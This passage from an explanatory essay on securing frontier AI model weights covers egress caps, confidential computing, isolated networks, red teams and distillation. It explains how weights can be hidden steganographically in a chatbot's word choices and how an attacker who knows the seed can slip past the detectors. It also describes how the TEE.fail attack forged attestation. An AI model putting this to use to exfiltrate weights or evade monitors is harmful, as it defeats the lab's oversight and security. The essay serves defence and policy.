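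A lab can easily set an output limit too high to prevent theft. RAND suggests that a lab could give each of about 50 researchers 1 GB of output a month. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could take 600 GB in a year, more than a complete four-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model.

The cap should also be physical, such as a cable that can't carry more, so that hacked software can't raise it. And it has to cover every way out. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that draws on 21 experts, lists covert channels and the separate networks that administrators use to manage machines as routes for stolen weights.

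A cap on total traffic can't protect a model in public use. A service that produces a trillion tokens a day, at four bytes each, sends out four terabytes of ordinary answers. That is as much data as four copies of a one-terabyte model, or 80 years' worth of RAND's level 4 allowance. Capping each server separately doesn't help either, because an attacker who controlled 10,000 servers would need only 100 megabytes from each to copy the model.

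RAND's experts argued heatedly about egress limits, which cap how much data can leave a system. Some called them incredibly useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Each view makes sense for some systems. A strict cap suits a research server that sends back a few charts, but it would stop a chatbot from working.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

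An attacker who controls one of a chatbot's servers can smuggle out the weights in the chatbot's answers. Long strings of numbers would be easy to spot, so a careful attacker would hide the data in the choice of words, a technique called steganography. Where "big" and "large" are about equally likely to come next, the server can send "big" for 0 and "large" for 1. An accomplice with an ordinary account then reads the bits from the answers.

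*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a way to detect weights being smuggled out in a model's answers. A server picks each token using random-looking numbers calculated from a starting value, the seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should get the same answer. The lab logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a trusted machine recomputes a random sample of the answers to look for tokens that differ.

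Some tokens differ even when no one is hiding data in them. Chips round their sums, so the result depends slightly on the order of addition. This can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied, which happened for about 2% of tokens in the experiments. An attacker has to hide data among these near ties to avoid detection.

On a model with 30 billion parameters, the method left less than 0.5% of the traffic available for hidden data. If a one-terabyte model sends out a terabyte of answers a day, the method would lengthen the theft of its weights from about a day to more than 200 days. At four terabytes a day, the theft would take about 50 days. The paper gives the false alarm rate as under 1% in its summary but as 0.01% in the main text.

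The trusted machine can typically check an answer three to ten times as fast as a model writes one, because it processes the finished answer all at once. But a state would try to break each of the method's assumptions, which are that nobody has tampered with that machine or the logs, that the attacker can't predict which answers it will check, and that the data has no other way out.

A detector also needs a sound rule for when to raise an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested the earlier detector on series of 250 responses, raising an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. It raised false alarms on nearly every harmless series and completely missed the simpler of two attacks. This was a harsh test, since Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine evidence from many responses.

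The new test keeps a score for each of several kinds of mismatch and averages the scores. Each score starts at 1. Once mismatches have become more common than in honest traffic, the test multiplies each score after every response, by a number above 1 if the response contains that kind of mismatch and by a number below 1 if it doesn't. The alarm goes off when the average reaches 200. Honest traffic has at most a 1-in-200 chance of setting it off, however long the monitoring lasts, and allowing for possible errors in measuring honest traffic raises that limit to 1%. The test caught the simpler attack every time, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model, and gave no false alarms.

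It did less well against an attacker who knew the seed and so could tell exactly which choices were close. On one 30-billion-parameter model, it never caught this attack, even at 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, an attacker could still extract a terabyte in about nine months from a trillion tokens a day. A real monitor would see far more than 250 responses, but that helps only if the attack produces more mismatches than the test allows for in honest traffic. A 256-bit encryption key could leak in only about 8,400 tokens, or a few long answers, which is another reason to keep keys off the servers that handle customer requests.

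### Confidential computing and the $1,000 attack

Confidential computing protects the weights while a chip is using them, when ordinary encryption no longer does:

1. The maker builds a secret key into the chip.
2. When the server starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and uses its key to sign the fingerprint.
3. The lab's own system checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs.
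4. If both are right, the lab sends the key that decrypts the weights. The chip uses that key inside a protected area that the server's administrator can't read.

Confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted in memory while the model runs, should stop a dishonest administrator, a hacked operating system or a curious employee of a cloud company from reading them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important, but in 2024 the versions for AI chips were not yet mature and did not protect against physical attacks.

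In October 2025 researchers showed how much that gap mattered with an attack called TEE.fail, named after the "trusted execution environment", the technical term for the protected area. SecurityWeek reported that the team, from Purdue University and Georgia Tech, placed a small device between a server's processor and its memory to record the traffic. The processor encrypts that traffic, but SC Media reported that Intel and AMD chips do so deterministically, so the same data in the same place always has the same encrypted form. The researchers could work out secret keys by watching for repeats.

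The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), but earlier estimates for such a setup were around $170,000. Two similar attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared weeks before.

The stolen keys included some that processors use to sign statements about their software. The researchers could also use these keys to defeat Nvidia's confidential computing, so that an unprotected machine passed the check in step 3. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the underlying weakness is that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the main processor for part of their protection. An attacker who can forge the processor's signature may therefore get the key that decrypts the weights.

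AMD announced no fix for the attack described in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because it considers physical attacks outside what the product is meant to stop, and Intel did not plan one either. That position is defensible for a chip maker, since the attacker has to get a device into the machine, but it leaves a risk for a lab that expects a state to bribe a data-centre technician. Confidential computing still makes remote theft much harder, but the lab also needs guards, inspections and chip enclosures that erase the keys when someone opens them.

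Software is also a problem, because a chip can check that each program is on the approved list and still let several approved operations, run in a certain order, copy out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest either checking whole sequences of operations, which a research design from 2024 can do, or allowing only a few large operations that experts have examined together. Either would take a lot of work, and chip makers need years to add new protections to their hardware.

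### Networks with no way out

Level 5 requires an isolated network, which Thiergart and colleagues divide into two parts. Staff and AI agents write code and run experiments in the outer part. The inner part consists of weight enclaves, which hold the weights and allow only tested and signed programs to run. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and this limit works even if nobody notices the theft.

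The buildings would follow many of the rules for rooms where American officials handle top-secret intelligence. They would have pairs of interlocking doors, no wireless devices and, where safety codes allow, no windows. Metal shielding would keep nearby spies from picking up the faint radio signals that computers give off. Each link between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different makers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic.

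A remote hacker has no direct route into an isolated network, but software, training data and spare parts still have to enter it. Any of these can carry an attack, as infected USB drives have done. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding outside data in a separate area until the lab has screened it, but they concede that current screening can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker. A single exception can also undo the isolation, as the service for installing software did in OpenAI's tests in July.

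Isolation suits a model that a lab keeps for its own use. The draft is aimed mainly at a lab that has nearly automated its AI research, where the best model is more valuable for research than for serving customers. The egress cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave. That may not hold once thousands of AI agents are writing code all day. To reduce the output, the draft suggests removing the model's written reasoning before its answers leave, or sending out only a plan for weaker models to carry out.

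RAND proposed keeping a publicly available model in a sealed device that could run or fine-tune it but had no command for releasing the weights. Certificate authorities, which vouch for websites' identities, already keep their signing keys in similar devices. But a key is tiny, while a leading model has to run across many chips at once. RAND knew of no such device for AI models in 2024.

### Hardware suppliers and hired attackers

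Someone who alters a chip during manufacture can bypass every protection described so far. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to list their suppliers, buy from approved ones and inspect critical parts with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. These inspections can catch counterfeit parts and added components, but they are much less likely to catch a subtle change among billions of transistors, or altered firmware that carries a genuine signature. A lab can also buy encryption devices from two makers, but it has much less choice of AI chips.

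Hired attackers, called a red team, can show whether all these measures work together. At level 3, RAND calls for an elite, well-funded outside team with the system's source code and an employee's login, because a real attacker might have all three. At level 4, the testers need experience of foreign intelligence services, and they also start from the server that holds the weights and look for a way out. The lab also tests the protected area's isolation by running a harmless program inside it that keeps trying to copy itself to the internet.

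A red team's failure to steal the weights is weak evidence that a state would fail, because a state can spend years on the attempt instead of weeks and could threaten an engineer's family. The team's successes are more useful because each one reveals something to fix. AI models that can hack have made some of this testing much cheaper, so a lab could repeat it after every important change instead of waiting for an annual review.

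RAND also suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server, where employees have no reason to open it, and raising an alarm if anyone opens it. Many of its experts doubted that this works. A patient intruder may recognise the fake, but making one costs almost nothing.

### The price and the delay

Nobody appears to have published a reliable cost estimate for level 5. *After Mythos*, a policy paper from IAPS, recommends a small pilot project to find out whether advanced protections are feasible for a model in use and what they cost.

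RAND's 5% rule would give a lab with 5,000 employees a security team of 250. That is more than the 100 or so that RAND suggested for level 4, probably because RAND was thinking of the smaller labs of 2024. New buildings and specialised chips would cost more than the staff, and a lab can't add either at short notice. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that containing a suspected attack can mean losing valuable computing time, which gives a lab a reason to let the machines run while it investigates. It also warns that some ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the amount of data that AI systems move.

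Thiergart and colleagues hope to reduce the cost by letting labs prepare now and switch on full protection within six months of deciding they need it. This would be cheaper than running at level 5 all the time, but it only works if labs decide early, because a state could steal the model during those six months or before the lab realised how dangerous it was.

Researchers' more immediate complaint is that security would slow them down. RAND admits that many existing ways of working, including popular software for debugging models and studying how they work inside, would break its level 3 rules because they give full access to the weights. Safety researchers use such tools, so a badly designed restriction meant to prevent theft could also make models harder to understand. The level 5 draft might also rule out training one model across several data centres, because the enclaves may not connect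 directly and any data above the cap would have to travel on encrypted disks.

Good interfaces and the two-part network should prevent some of this delay, since most experiments don't need direct access to the best model's weights. A lab can also apply the strictest rules only to the models that would do the most harm if stolen. The rules would still slow work somewhat, and a lab that adopted them alone might fall behind its competitors, which is the best argument for requiring them of every lab.

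### Help that only a government can give

A private company can interview an applicant's references and check for a criminal record, but it can't search intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues describe their vetting scheme as the strongest a private company could feasibly run, and they leave open whether it is strong enough. Government clearance would be more thorough, but the United States normally gives it only to citizens, so requiring it would exclude many of the foreign researchers the labs depend on.

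The NSA certifies some encryption devices to a higher standard than those in the draft, but only the government and its contractors can get them. Only they can use a programme that certifies trusted chip factories, too. IAPS also proposes that the NSA extend its existing industry partnerships to AI developers and data centres, so that it could offer them help with detecting and analysing threats.

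Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, goes further in an essay for IFP, a think tank, and proposes a national effort to reach level 5. The government's published work so far is more modest. In July 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, released *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft study of threats to AI data centres that includes basic recommendations. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft responds to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for standards for high-security data centres. The agenda for a NIST workshop that month (NIST, 2026) included talks on the level 5 draft and on a RAND standard for level 3.

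Labs have reasons to be wary of this help. An agency that vets their staff and watches their networks could gain influence over them, and foreign customers might trust them less. Governments also get hacked. But no company can build its own foreign intelligence service, and a lab can accept warnings and certified equipment without giving an agency access to its weights.

### Copying by distillation

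Some people question whether weights are worth so much effort to protect, since a competitor can copy many of a model's abilities by training on its answers. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) gave this argument new support and named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said that Moonshot AI, for example, had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. They called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of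 data obtained this way.

The advisory's dates are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek copied models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. It also says DeepSeek trained R1 on the copied models, though R1 first appeared in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1, or they may have got the dates wrong. The discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details, though it doesn't undermine the whole accusation.

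Egress limits don't help against distillation, because ten billion tokens would be only 1% of a day's output for a service that produces a trillion a day. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies also spread their requests over many routes, including resellers that hide who the customer is, and switched automatically when a provider blocked one. The agencies advise American companies to share information about suspicious activity, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, and look for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can. Altered answers could harm an honest customer suspected by mistake, and the copiers already run quality checks to detect such answers.

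Even so, distillation gives a competitor less than theft would:

| | Distillation | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the competitor gets | Examples of the model's answers | The model itself |
| Extra work | Training another model, which may end up weaker | Setting up computers to run it |
| Models the lab hasn't released | Out of reach without access to them | Included, if the thief can get to them |
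| Answers the lab's filters block | Missing, unless the competitor gets round the filters | Available once the thief removes the model's trained refusals |
| What the lab can do | Block accounts and alter answers | Nothing once the copy is out |

A distilled model learns mainly from the questions its makers thought to ask, so it may miss abilities that they never tested. The difference between distillation and theft matters most for unreleased models. Competitors can't query the models that found weaknesses in internet cryptography, but a thief with the weights could run them on any problem. *After Mythos* put China's AI industry about seven to eight months behind the American frontier in 2026, despite the distillation that the agencies describe. That gap suggests that distillation doesn't fully substitute for having the model, though chip shortages may explain part of it.

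The theft of research methods is a better reason to doubt that protecting the weights is enough. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a lab can't protect these methods by locking away a single file, because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories.
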